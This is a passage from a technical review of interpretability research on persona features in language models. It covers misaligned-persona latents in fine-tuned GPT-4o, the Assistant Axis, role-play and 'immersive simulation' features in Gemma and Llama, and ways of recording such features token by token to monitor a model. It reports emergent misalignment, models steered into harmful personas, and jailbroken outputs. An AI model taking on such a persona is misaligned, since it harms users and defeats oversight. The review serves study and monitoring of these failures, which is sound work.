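Misaligned-persona latents such as #10 can steer a model either toward or away from misalignment. Many of the best repairing latents work in only one direction, since adding them repairs a misaligned model but subtracting them from the original GPT-4o produces little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned-persona latents cause misalignment, while the Assistant latents protect against it.

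A plausible reason is that removing the Assistant does not determine which character replaces it. Subtracting #-1 produces a whimsical writer, and most whimsical writers are harmless. Adding #-1 to a misaligned model, by contrast, specifies a character who gives sensible advice. Subtracting a villain latent also does not specify a replacement, but post-training has made the Assistant the most likely one.

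An experiment by Lu and colleagues fits this explanation. They began 2,750 conversations by asking a model to play one of 275 roles, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the model's usual Assistant state, the more often the model went on to give harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies close to the Assistant state were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Among characters far from the Assistant, how often the model gave harmful answers depended greatly on the role. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

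Vetter and colleagues found related patterns in open models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice suppressed features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the Assistant's identity. Adding suppressed features back reduced misalignment about as well as subtracting misaligned ones. Subtraction worked best on a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations, where it brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fields.

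The main misalignment latent that Kassem and colleagues found can steer a model in both directions, but not equally well. Adding it to the base model strongly induced misalignment, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect.

OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one. Its evidence covers only misaligned personas in models whose weights had changed. Testing the idea for other characters requires a measure of how far a model has moved from the Assistant.

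### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues built such a measure without an SAE. Their Assistant Axis is a single direction in the residual stream, and they computed it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as follows.

1. They listed 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. With 240 questions, this gave 1,200 responses per role.
2. A judge model removed responses that did not express the role.
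3. For each role $j$, they averaged the residual stream over the response tokens to get a role vector $r_j$.
4. They did the same for 1,200 default responses, which used either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself". This gave the Assistant vector $\mu_A$.
5. They subtracted the mean of the $n$ role vectors in which the model fully played the role:

$$a = \mu_A - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j.$$

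The projection $x(t) \cdot a / \|a\|$ then gives the position of token $t$ along the axis, with high values near the Assistant.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without labelling which vector was the Assistant. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis in all three models. The default Assistant lay almost at one end of it, near roles such as consultant and reviewer, while bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards the other end. So for this set of roles, characters differ mainly in how similar they are to the Assistant.

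Much of the axis seems to come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Consistent with this, a base-model dictionary already contained #-1.

An SAE latent can distinguish characters that the axis cannot. As an invented example, suppose the Assistant's average state is (4, 0), an angel's is (1, 2) and a demon's is (1, −2). The two roles average (1, 0), and subtracting that from the Assistant's state gives the axis, (3, 0). The Assistant projects to 4 on the axis and both roles project to 1, so the projection separates the roles from the Assistant but not from each other. A latent with direction (0, −1) would have an activation of 2 for the demon and zero for the other two.

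The axis also depends on which roles the researchers chose, whereas an SAE learns its directions without labels. Like any mean-difference projection, the axis gives a value at every token, but when the subject changes, that value also reflects much besides character. On ordinary chats, all the directions that separate the roles together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

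Steering moderately away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt the character in the prompt. Steering further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, even when the prompt asked for an economist or a debugger. A direction cannot show which parts of the Assistant disappear as steering increases, so the next step is to look at individual features.

### Three kinds of speaker in Gemma

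Danilov and colleagues compared the features of three kinds of speaker in Gemma-3-4B: the default Assistant, a persona the user assigned, and a character in a story the user requested. They used 42,500 prompts, each with a 50-token reply.

The Assistant and role-play prompts began as the same 100 everyday messages. The researchers rewrote each message to express each of 25 emotions, aimed in turn at the model, the user and somebody else, which gave 7,500 Assistant prompts. For role-play, they added a system prompt that told the model to play a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy, which gave 30,000 role-play prompts. The other 5,000 prompts asked for a story in which a character expresses one of the emotions.

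They recorded SAE features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34 layers, on the five turn-boundary tokens, on "you" in the user's message, and on "I" in the reply. They dropped features that fired in too few samples or about equally in every setting. At the turn boundary, they also dropped features that vanished when the prompt was reworded, for example from "You are" to "Respond as".

They then steered with each remaining feature, adding or subtracting twice its peak activation on 12 test prompts. A judge model compared the 72 outputs with unsteered ones, and they removed features without a consistent effect. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 92% of outputs. This left 108 of about 11,800 features, 225 of about 31,400 and 196 of about 26,400 at the three layers. About half fell into the four classes below. The others changed structure such as punctuation, echoed the emotions in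 the prompts, or had weak or inconsistent effects.

| Class | Effect of adding the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid, literary text | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | A register, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | A field of meaning, such as machinery or dogs | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | Traits or identity of the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

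To rule out effects that any strong steering would produce, Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions per layer, of which 36, 30 and 20 passed the same consistency test at the three layers. Of those that passed, 69% to 85% had effects too inconsistent across settings to classify, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. None of these random directions brought out the Assistant. This is good evidence that the Assistant effects are specific to the features, though random SAE latents would have been a stricter control because they point towards things the model represents.

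Of the 15 Assistant-inducing features, six give a persona one of the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or comforting the user. Five change what the speaker is, for example by making a dog character say that it is a language model. The remaining four, all at layer 9, replace the persona with the Assistant, which then discusses how it would play the role. Three of these four also worked after the persona had given a reply, but only when the steering covered part of a later user message. Processing the user's turn may largely determine which character Gemma speaks as. If so, some other mechanism would have to produce a character that first appears halfway through a reply.

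### What a role-play persona keeps

The Assistant's features stay active when Gemma plays an assigned persona and mostly disappear when it writes a story. The table shows each feature's density, which here means the percentage of samples in which the feature fires at its most active position.

| Feature (layer) | Effect of adding it | Assistant | Robot | Jane | Jamy | Poppy | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
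| 143 (17) | Comforts the user | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| 2575 (9) | Mentions being an AI | 94.9 | 98.9 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| 2439 (17) | Says it is there to help | 85.4 | 69.3 | 28.5 | 8.4 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| 794 (22) | Mentions being Gemma, from Google | 86.2 | 67.7 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

The same pattern holds for the full set of surviving features. Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its mean activation there was at least half its highest value in any setting. The Assistant setting shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-play setting at the three layers, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story setting. The personas grew more distinct with depth, as the Assistant and all four personas shared 24 features at layer 9 but only 9 at layer 22.

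Density overstates how active the Assistant's features remain in other personas. Feature 2575 fires in almost half of Poppy's samples, but its mean activation there is less than a fifth of its mean for the Assistant. Even feature 143, which almost always fires, is roughly half as strong for three of the personas as it is for the Assistant.

The design may also exaggerate the contrast with stories, because many of the Assistant and role-play samples contain the same emotional user messages and the story samples contain none. A feature for comforting the user could be active for every persona because there is a user to comfort, whether or not the persona has an Assistant core. Two other results are harder to explain this way. Feature 2575 is active for Jane and Jamy, although nothing in the prompt "You are Jane, an English teacher" suggests an AI. And steering with five of the six habit features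 changed role-play personas but not story characters.

Danilov and colleagues repeated the study in Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs from a different group with twice as many latents. They found nine habit and identity features, which fired on average in 74% of Assistant samples and 56% of role-play samples, and in at most 0.1% of story samples. So the result is not specific to Gemma or to Google's SAEs, but it may still depend on the kinds of prompt and the four personas, which were the same for both models.

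### Immersive simulation mode

Eleven of Gemma's 92 narrative features unexpectedly bring the Assistant back, either as a commentator or through its style, when subtracted from a persona or story. The prose also becomes plainer, as one would expect. Subtracting four of the Assistant-inducing features has the opposite effect and makes the text more literary.

To measure this, Danilov and colleagues built their own axis from the Assistant to the four personas. They steered the model with each feature and subtracted the movement they would expect from a random SAE latent at the same angle to the axis. Adding any of the eleven narrative features moved the model towards the personas, and subtracting it moved the model towards the Assistant. At the layer where each feature's effect was largest, the gap between adding and subtracting was 1.0 to 3.7 times the spread among random latents, so the weakest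 features were not very unusual. Their p-values were tiny because the effect was consistent across prompts, not because it was large. Results for the four Assistant-inducing features were more mixed, and one moved the model in the wrong direction.

Of the eleven features, 4360 and 133 at layer 9 separate the settings best. Danilov and colleagues regard them as parts of an "immersive simulation mode", in which the model writes from inside a character instead of describing one. When they asked Gemma to be Lyra, an elven archivist, it normally began with her spectacles, her velvet robe and the scent of old parchment. When they subtracted feature 133, it cheerfully introduced itself as Lyra the archivist and said little more. Feature 4360 seems to start the mode around the turn boundary, while 133 stays active during character speech. In Llama, a single feature at layer 15 plays a similar role.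 A sample counts toward the densities below if the feature fires on any of its tokens.

| Feature | Assistant | Jane | Other three personas | Story on request | Story continued from an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7 | 98.3 | 90.8–100 | 100 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3 | 45.0 | 97.5–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 101460 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.9–100 | 100 | 85.8 |

Jane has a low value for feature 133. Her tone is the closest of any persona's to the Assistant's, so Gemma can apparently play her half the time without leaving its usual manner.

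In the default Assistant samples, where nobody had asked for a character, feature 133 fired most often when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16.2%), and in about 6% of playful messages. In one playful message, a user asked Gemma, as a "wise digital oracle", to settle a quarrel over a shared drive. Gemma began with a stage direction about adjusting its digital spectacles, then asked sensible questions about the dispute. With feature 133 subtracted, it asked similar questions without mentioning spectacles. When feature 133 fired in these samples, its peak averaged 68, compared with 202 to 341 for the personas, so these episodes may be weaker versions of the same state.

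In three of the multi-turn conversations that drew Llama into the mode, Llama kept repeating safety refusals while the mode's feature was active. The feature alone is therefore not enough to produce in-character writing, and the researchers do not claim that it is.

Danilov and colleagues found no feature in Gemma that adds only the Assistant's way of speaking. They suggest that the model speaks this way by default when immersive simulation mode is off. GPT-4o's feature #-1 closely resembles the missing feature, so the finding may not extend to larger models, or the researchers may have filtered out an equivalent in Gemma. For someone monitoring Gemma, the most direct sign that the Assistant is speaking may be that no narrative feature is active.

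### Replacement, layering or breakdown

These findings suggest three accounts of what happens when an unwanted character takes over. In a replacement, the new character replaces the Assistant. In layering, the new character is added to an Assistant core that stays active. In a breakdown, the model loses some of its ability to keep characters apart, so no single character is fully in control. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposed this last account but did not measure SAE latents, so the bottom row of the table is inferred from the paper's idea.

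| Account | Features of the Assistant | Features of the other character |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Fall to near zero | Rise as the Assistant's fall |
| Layering | Stay active, perhaps more weakly | Rise without shutting off the Assistant's |
| Breakdown | Stop tracking who is speaking | Several characters' features mix, or vary between runs |

The GPT-4o results look like replacement, because #-1 falls and #10 rises in the same fine-tuned models, but an average over many prompts doesn't show what happens on each one. If an Assistant feature averages 10 in the original model and 7 in the misaligned one, it might have dropped to zero on 30% of prompts, which would be replacement, or to 7 on every prompt, which would be closer to layering. Under TopK, #-1 could also drop to zero just because other latents rose. The repair experiments don't have this problem, because steering with #-1 changes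 the model's behaviour regardless of the SAE's activations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the replacement account's claim that the misaligned character exists before fine-tuning. The study found a small set of directions in the original model that were shared across four unrelated domains. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misalignment. But an existing character could be layered over the Assistant instead of replacing it, so the experiment does not decide between the two accounts.

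Layering has the most direct feature-level evidence, but that evidence comes from characters the user requested (janitors, teachers, robots and dogs). Some unwanted characters also seem to keep parts of the Assistant. Gemma's oracle still tried to settle the quarrel, and Gemma 3 27B sometimes added disclaimers while Vetter and colleagues steered it into its harmful persona. The default samples in which feature 133 fired would allow a better test. If layering is correct, features such as 143 and 2575 should remain active in those samples. This can't be checked from the published densities, which pool those samples with ordinary ones.

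The evidence for a breakdown comes mainly from questionnaires. Costa and Vicente tested three versions each of four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on secure code and one fine-tuned on insecure code. Each version played 100 personas and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 48% for the secure version and 73% for the insecure version. The insecure version's personas were also less consistent, with repeated answers to the same question differing by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two for the secure version and none for the original.

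General damage does not seem to explain these changes. Training on insecure code caused no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still answered every item correctly on a simple lookup task with the same response format. A switch to a villain character does not explain them well either. Original models playing toxic characters rated care and fairness low, whereas most insecure models, which were given no role, rated almost everything high. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a deceptive villain might also claim to care about fairness.

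Costa and Vicente then looked inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded the residual stream at the end of 1,000 persona prompts and measured how many directions the personas varied along, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Four directions with variance 4 each give a ratio of 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the ratio is only about 1.5. Moving every persona the same distance towards a villain would leave the ratio unchanged, so a drop means that the personas have become less varied in some respect.

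At the last layer, the participation ratio in the insecure model was 10.5% below the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure model. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the secure model was only about half a point. The last layers mostly prepare the next token, so the drop could reflect a narrower choice of opening words. In smaller open models, the participation ratio instead rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. Secure code also caused much of the inconsistency in the questionnaires, which lowers confidence that the effect is specific to misalignment.

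The breakdown account also cannot by itself explain why a model writes as the Assistant at token 5 and as another character at token 200 of the same response, because fine-tuning causes the breakdown and the weights do not change while the model writes. A breakdown could still make such a switch more likely by weakening the model's hold on its current character. Costa and Vicente accept that a breakdown can coexist with a shift towards a darker persona. On present evidence, layering seems to best describe characters that a user requests, and partial replacement seems to best describe misalignment caused by fine-tuning.

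None of these results shows whether the Assistant's features fall before the other character's features rise. The GPT-4o and open-model comparisons average over tokens and prompts, the Assistant Axis averages over the tokens of a response, and the Gemma densities count samples. Suppose an Assistant feature has values of 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 over the six tokens of one reply, and a villain feature has values of 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3. In another reply, the values are 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 for the Assistant feature and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 for the villain feature. Each feature has the same average in both replies. In the first, the Assistant feature drops two tokens before the villain feature rises, so it would give the earlier warning. In the second, the villain feature rises two tokens before the Assistant feature drops.

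## Recording a persona feature token by token

To tell those two replies apart, a researcher needs each feature's value at every token. Recording these values is simple with an SAE and a known latent, but several recording choices can make them rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the character.

### From a prompt to a trajectory

1. Choose the layer and the SAE. A latent belongs to one dictionary at one layer, so this choice usually follows from the search that found it. Very late layers are a poor choice for anyone who also wants to steer. Danilov and colleagues had an SAE for Gemma's layer 29 but dropped it because trial steering there had little effect on the text.
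2. Sample several responses per prompt and save the exact tokens, including the system message and the turn boundary.
3. Obtain the residual stream $x(t)$, either by saving it while the model writes or by running the finished text through the model afterwards.
4. Encode each $x(t)$ with the SAE. Keep the latent's activation $z_i(t)$ and the raw projection $p_i(t) = d_i \cdot x(t)$, where the decoder direction $d_i$ has length 1.
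5. Normalise both numbers against ordinary Assistant responses.
6. Average over many responses, but keep the individual trajectories too.

Re-running finished text gives the same vectors as live recording, apart from rounding, because $x(t)$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. Re-running is faster because the model can process all the tokens at once. It must use the same weights and repeat any steering. Saving only the text is risky because the tokenizer may split it into different tokens from the ones the model generated.

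If a different model does the re-run, the trajectory describes that model's activations rather than those of the model that generated the text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) ran transcripts from agents based on Llama 3.3 70B through Gemma 2 2B to see how long a malicious instruction stayed detectable in Gemma's activations. A persona feature measured this way would show how Gemma represents the speaker, which may differ from Llama's internal state when it generated the text.

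The full vectors for a 1,000-token response from Gemma 2 2B take up 4.6 MB at two bytes per number, so 10,000 responses need 46 GB. Keeping only one latent's activation and projection for those 10,000 responses takes about 40 MB. The full vectors are worth keeping if the researcher may later want to look for other latents in the same responses.

The model chooses token $t+1$ from its state at token $t$, so the feature's value on a cruel word is recorded after the model has chosen that word. The trajectory should therefore start at $t = 0$, the last token of the turn boundary, to include the state from which the model chooses its first token.

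### Activation and projection

The latent's activation is easier to interpret than the projection because the SAE has already separated the latent from the others. But a threshold or TopK can set the activation to zero, whereas the projection has a value at every token.

Luo and colleagues measured how long the projection stays raised after a feature fires. For a lag of $\tau$ tokens they computed

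$$R_i(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(t+\tau) \mid z_i(t) > 0] - \mathbb{E}[p_i(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[p_i(t) \mid z_i(t) > 0] - \mathbb{E}[p_i(t)]}.$$

If the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the feature fires and 3 ten tokens later, then $R_i(10) = 0.5$. The tests used ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia-160M. The median $R_i$ fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and roughly as $\tau^{-0.9}$ in text made by joining sentences from unrelated documents. On these curves, the median $R_i$ at 100 tokens is about 23% of its one-token value in natural text, but less than 2% in the joined text.

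So the projection carries information about the continuing context, some of which the activation may miss. But part of the persistence may come from later firings of the same feature, which the measure does not exclude. The measure also covers features in general, and a persona feature could behave differently.

The projection has a different weakness, because other latents can contribute to it. In the earlier toy example, latent 4's score stayed at 1.98 while its TopK activation fell to zero. At the second token, 1.5 of that 1.98 came from the first coordinate, which is latent 1's own direction. The part from the second coordinate had fallen from 1.2 to 0.48. The constant score therefore hid a real drop, though a smaller one than the TopK activation suggested. GPT-4o's sarcasm latents have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that these latents' decoder directions overlap far more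 than those of random latents, so the projection onto #31 will tend to rise whenever #89 is active.

When the projection stays high but the activation drops to zero, checking which latents became active at that token can help explain the difference. If one of them has a similar direction, it probably accounts for the projection. If they are all unrelated, the persona latent may have dropped out of the top $k$.

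### Normalising and averaging

The residual stream may grow longer over a response for reasons unrelated to character. Suppose its length is 100 at token 10 and 150 at token 200, while the cosine of its angle to the decoder direction stays at 0.04. The projection then rises from 4 to 6 although the direction's share of the state has not changed. A comparison with ordinary Assistant responses at the same position removes this effect:

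$$\tilde{p}_i(t) = \frac{p_i(t) - \mu_i(t)}{\sigma_i(t)},$$

where $\mu_i(t)$ and $\sigma_i(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projection at token $t$ of the ordinary responses. If the means are 3 and 4.5 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.75, the normalised value is 2 at both positions. The ordinary responses should answer similar prompts, or differences in topic will enter the score. For an activation that is nearly always zero in ordinary responses, the standard deviation is too small to divide by, and a scale based on the persona works better. Danilov and colleagues compared Gemma's feature 133 with its average peak when the model plays a requested persona. In ten-turn emotional conversations, its peaks averaged 72% of that level, and in neutral ones 0.9%.

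Averaging over responses can also create a rise that no single response contains. Suppose half the responses are 50-token refusals in which a villain latent stays at 0, and the other half are 200-token rants in which it stays at 4. The average is 2 up to token 50 and 4 afterwards, because only the rants are longer than 50 tokens. Comparing responses of similar length avoids this. Averaging can also make sudden switches look like a gradual takeover, because the average climbs smoothly if the latent jumps from 0 to 4 at a different token in each response. Plotting individual trajectories reveals the jumps. It also helps to align the responses at the point where an annotator, reading only the text, marks the change of character.

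### Which tokens to record

The turn boundary occurs once before each reply, so activations there can be compared across replies of any length. In Gemma it has five tokens: an end-of-turn marker, a newline, a start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and another newline. Danilov and colleagues chose these positions partly because earlier work had found that the final newline predicts the emotion a model goes on to express. An activation measured at the boundary shows how the model is set to begin its reply, but not what happens later in it.

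The word "I" is a natural place to look for a speaker's identity, but it occurs irregularly. A numbered list of criminal suggestions may not contain it, and in a quotation it refers to somebody else. In the Gemma study, samples containing "I" had an average of 2.35 occurrences, and the researchers kept only the highest activation in each sample. This makes a feature look more common because it has repeated chances to fire. A feature that fires independently on 40% of occurrences fires at least once in 64% of samples with two occurrences. Danilov and colleagues therefore required features at these positions to fire in 60% of samples, compared with 40% at the boundary.

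Getting a persona latent's full trajectory requires recording its activation at every response token. The recording should keep the user's message separate from the response, because a user who quotes a villain can activate the latent before the model writes anything. Wang and colleagues' averages do not separate the two.

Gemma's two immersive-simulation features show why the choice of token positions matters. Feature 4360 fires briefly, mainly on the newline just before the reply, so a recording that began with the reply's first word would usually miss it. When it fires, its average peak is similar across personas: 52 in default Assistant samples and 55 to 70 for the four role-play personas. The useful information is therefore whether it fired, and one yes or no per response captures most of that. Feature 133 fires in long spans, so a researcher should record where each span begins and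 ends and how strong it is.

Individual peaks can mislead even when a feature tracks a whole passage. Latent #10, for example, peaks on harmless-looking tokens, and in Wang and colleagues' examples for the sarcasm latents, the highlighted tokens include a comma and the Spanish article "una". Testing whether #10 fires on the word "rob" would therefore understate how well it tracks the speaker. Comparing the latent's activation with the text sentence by sentence is safer, but it can locate the point where a character appears only to within about a sentence.

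### Mean, maximum, density and running average

Consider a ten-token response in which one latent has activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 12, 0 and another has a steady activation of 2. The running average in the table is

$$h(t) = \lambda\, h(t-1) + (1-\lambda)\, z(t),$$

with $h(0) = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, so each step keeps 80% of the old value and adds 20% of the new activation.

| Summary | Spiky latent | Steady latent |
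|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 20 | 20 |
| Maximum | 12 | 2 |
| Density (share of tokens) | 20% | 100% |
| Mean of tokens 1–5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Mean of tokens 6–10 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Running average at token 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Running average at token 3 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| Running average at token 8 | 0.52 | 1.66 |
| Running average at token 10 | 2.26 | 1.79 |

The two latents have the same mean and sum but differ in maximum and density, and none of these measures shows when the activity happened. The spiky latent's activation is 50% higher in the second half than in the first, but this difference depends on two tokens, an 8 followed by a 12. If the 12 had come first, the activation would seem to have fallen.

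The running average $h(t)$ starts at zero and rises gradually, so the steady latent appears to strengthen throughout the response even though its activation stays at 2. Anyone testing whether a persona grows could mistake this rise for a real increase. Dividing $h(t)$ by $1 - \lambda^t$ corrects the average to exactly 2 at every token. Starting the average earlier, in the prompt, also reduces the effect, but then the user's words influence the first values.

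Response length biases some summaries of a latent's activation. If a latent fires at random on 1% of tokens, it will fire at least once in 39% of 50-token responses and in 99% of 500-token responses. Counting the responses in which it ever fires would therefore make the persona seem more common in longer responses. The maximum and sum also tend to be higher in longer responses, but the mean over tokens does not have this bias.

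Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, compared the sum and the peak of each feature's activation over a turn, using an ordinary SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B. They listed the 128 features with the highest sums or peaks in each turn. A language model then read descriptions of those features and tried to pick the right turn out of ten. It succeeded 95% of the time with peaks and 87% with sums, because peaks bring out rare, specific details. Sums did better on two tests of how completely the features described a turn's general character, and peaks did better on one. The peak therefore suits a brief, distinctive event, but neither measure has a clear advantage for a character that lasts through the response.

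### What can distort the curve

Competition between latents may get worse as the text gets longer. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that activations vary along more dimensions at later positions, presumably because the model has more context to represent. Standard SAEs allow the same number of active latents at every position. Lubana and colleagues proved that if this number is no larger than the number of dimensions along which activations vary locally, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some nearly identical activations. A persona latent could therefore switch on and off more often towards the end of a long GPT-4o response, even if the character stayed the same. They did not test this on persona latents. Replacing TopK with a shared activation threshold would remove the direct competition between latents.

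Another cause of flicker is feature splitting, in which several latents each cover part of one concept. One latent may stop activating because a related one has started. Danilov and colleagues assumed about 2.5 latents per concept, based on measurements of other SAEs that mostly ranged from 1.5 to 3. A researcher should choose a small group of latents with similar top examples and steering effects before collecting the data, then plot the group's total activation alongside that of each latent.

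The SAE may also fit the text poorly. This could happen when the GPT-4o SAE, which was trained only on pre-training text, encodes chats. Der and colleagues trained an SAE for layer 21 only on Assistant turns, and its normalised squared error was 0.088 on new Assistant turns but 0.272 on user turns. Training on both kinds of turn reduced the user-turn error to 0.101. These SAEs encode whole-turn averages, so the exact figures don't apply to single tokens. But an SAE trained on polite replies may fit a villain's monologue as poorly as the Assistant-only SAE fit user turns.

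Length is another way for a response to leave the range on which the SAE learned. The GPT-4o dictionary used contexts of 1,024 tokens. If the system message and the user's question take up 900 tokens, the reply passes that limit after 124 tokens, and a long chain of thought lies almost entirely beyond it. The dictionary may still work there, but someone has to check. The simplest check is to plot the reconstruction error at each token,

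$$e(t) = \frac{\|x(t) - \hat{x}(t)\|^2}{\|x(t)\|^2},$$

below the persona trajectory. If the error doubles just as the persona latent fades, the fading may only reflect the poor fit. A low error is reassuring but not conclusive, because a persona direction can be a small part of the residual stream.

### Dictionaries built for slower signals

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, but a persona usually lasts for many tokens. Four newer methods make the dictionary respond to signals that change more slowly from token to token.

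| Method | Change within one response | Where the smoothness comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Visible at each token | Training rewards similarity between neighbouring tokens |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Visible, but divided between two codes | One code is a prediction from earlier tokens |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Not visible | Averaging leaves one value per turn |
| Persistent SAE | Visible after a delay | The recorded state is a running average |

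Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE sets aside 20% of its latents for high-level content. Besides the usual reconstruction error, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(u_t^{n}, u_{t-1}^{n})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp s(u_t^{n}, u_{t-1}^{m})}$$

plus a mirror-image term. Here $u_t^n$ holds the high-level activations at token $t$ of text $n$, $s$ is cosine similarity and $N$ is the number of texts in the batch. The loss is low when a token's high-level latents resemble those of the token before it more than those from other texts. Simple classifiers trained on the resulting latents identified a token's subject and source passage much better than with ordinary SAEs, with little or no loss on parts of speech.

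The method assumes that high-level content stays constant within a text, and a persona takeover would violate that assumption. But the trained encoder still processes each token separately, so it doesn't carry old values forward. When Bhalla and colleagues joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active latents changed with the passages. It is less certain that the method makes activations smoother. Luo and colleagues measured each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the residual stream, so a lower score means a smoother feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-level latents scored 0.10, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary SAE. In Pythia, they scored 0.18, worse than the ordinary SAE's 0.15.

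Temporal Feature Analysis, from Lubana and colleagues, divides each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. An attention module produces the predictable code $z_{\text{pred}}$, a sparse encoder produces the novel code $z_{\text{new}}$, and training minimises

$$\big\|x(t) - D^{\top}\big(z_{\text{pred}}(t) + z_{\text{new}}(t)\big) - b\big\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $b$ an offset. Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable code divides stories into events and follows exchanges between user and assistant along smooth paths. A villain's arrival would presumably appear first in the novel code and then move into the predictable one, so a fall in the novel code would not mean that the villain had left. Tracking one persona latent is also harder here because the combined code is dense. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on Gemma, it had about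 3,700 non-zero entries per token and explained 62% of the variance, while an ordinary SAE explained 73% with about 20 entries.

Der and colleagues' turn-averaged SAE keeps the standard loss but replaces each token's activation with the mean over the turn:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}))\big\|^2, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x(t).$$

Its error on turn averages was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary SAE. A model acting as judge rated the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn in 87.9% of paired comparisons. This preference disappeared when the researchers changed the judge's prompt, but a measure based on text embeddings also ranked them first.

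They also searched for persona features by comparing responses to system prompts that encouraged or discouraged evil behaviour. High-ranking turn-averaged features included role-play as evil personas and insulting speech. Summing the ordinary SAE's activations over the response revealed similar features. One of these, for harmful output from a jailbroken AI, ranked second for both evil and hallucination and first for sycophancy. It may respond to many kinds of departure from the Assistant rather than specifically to malice.

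The turn-averaged SAE can help find a persona feature but cannot show when the persona appears. It doesn't work on single tokens, where its error of 1.8 is worse than that of always predicting zero. Der and colleagues' nested version trains half the dictionary to reconstruct turn averages and the whole dictionary to reconstruct individual tokens. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.162, so it can produce a token-by-token trajectory. However, its features described turns less completely than the ordinary SAE's in the judge's comparisons.

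Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE builds the running average into the dictionary. Each latent has its own learned $\lambda_i$, and the decoder reconstructs $x(t)$ from the states $h_i(t)$ instead of the activations at that token. During training, $\lambda_i$ becomes large if carrying the latent's value forward reduces the reconstruction error. On Gemma, this SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as an ordinary one. In tests up to 350 tokens after a passage containing a malicious instruction, the instruction stayed detectable for longer in the states of the slowest 1% of latents than in the other representations.

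The method itself produces some of the smoothness in those states. On Gemma, the slow states scored 0.03 for jumpiness, but the token-by-token activations behind them scored 0.26, worse than the ordinary SAE's 0.14. A smooth curve from this method is therefore not evidence that the model's own representation of a character is smooth. The states also react late. One of Gemma's slow latents, for cosmology, has $\lambda_i = 0.918$. Without new activations, its state halves about every eight tokens, and it takes equally long to climb halfway to a new level. A persona latent with the same value would still be at 10% of its strength 27 tokens after the character had gone. Since the SAE computes both, a researcher can use the token-by-token activation to find when a change happened and the state to judge whether it lasted.

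## Testing whether the feature strengthens as the response proceeds

Recording a persona feature's activation at each token can show whether it strengthens as the model writes. No published study seems to report such a recording within single responses, for latent #10 or any other persona latent. The closest measurements mostly track whole turns of a conversation. The curve that each explanation predicts can still be derived mathematically, and the derivation shows that the most obvious plot can mislead.

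### Fixed character, accumulation or local content

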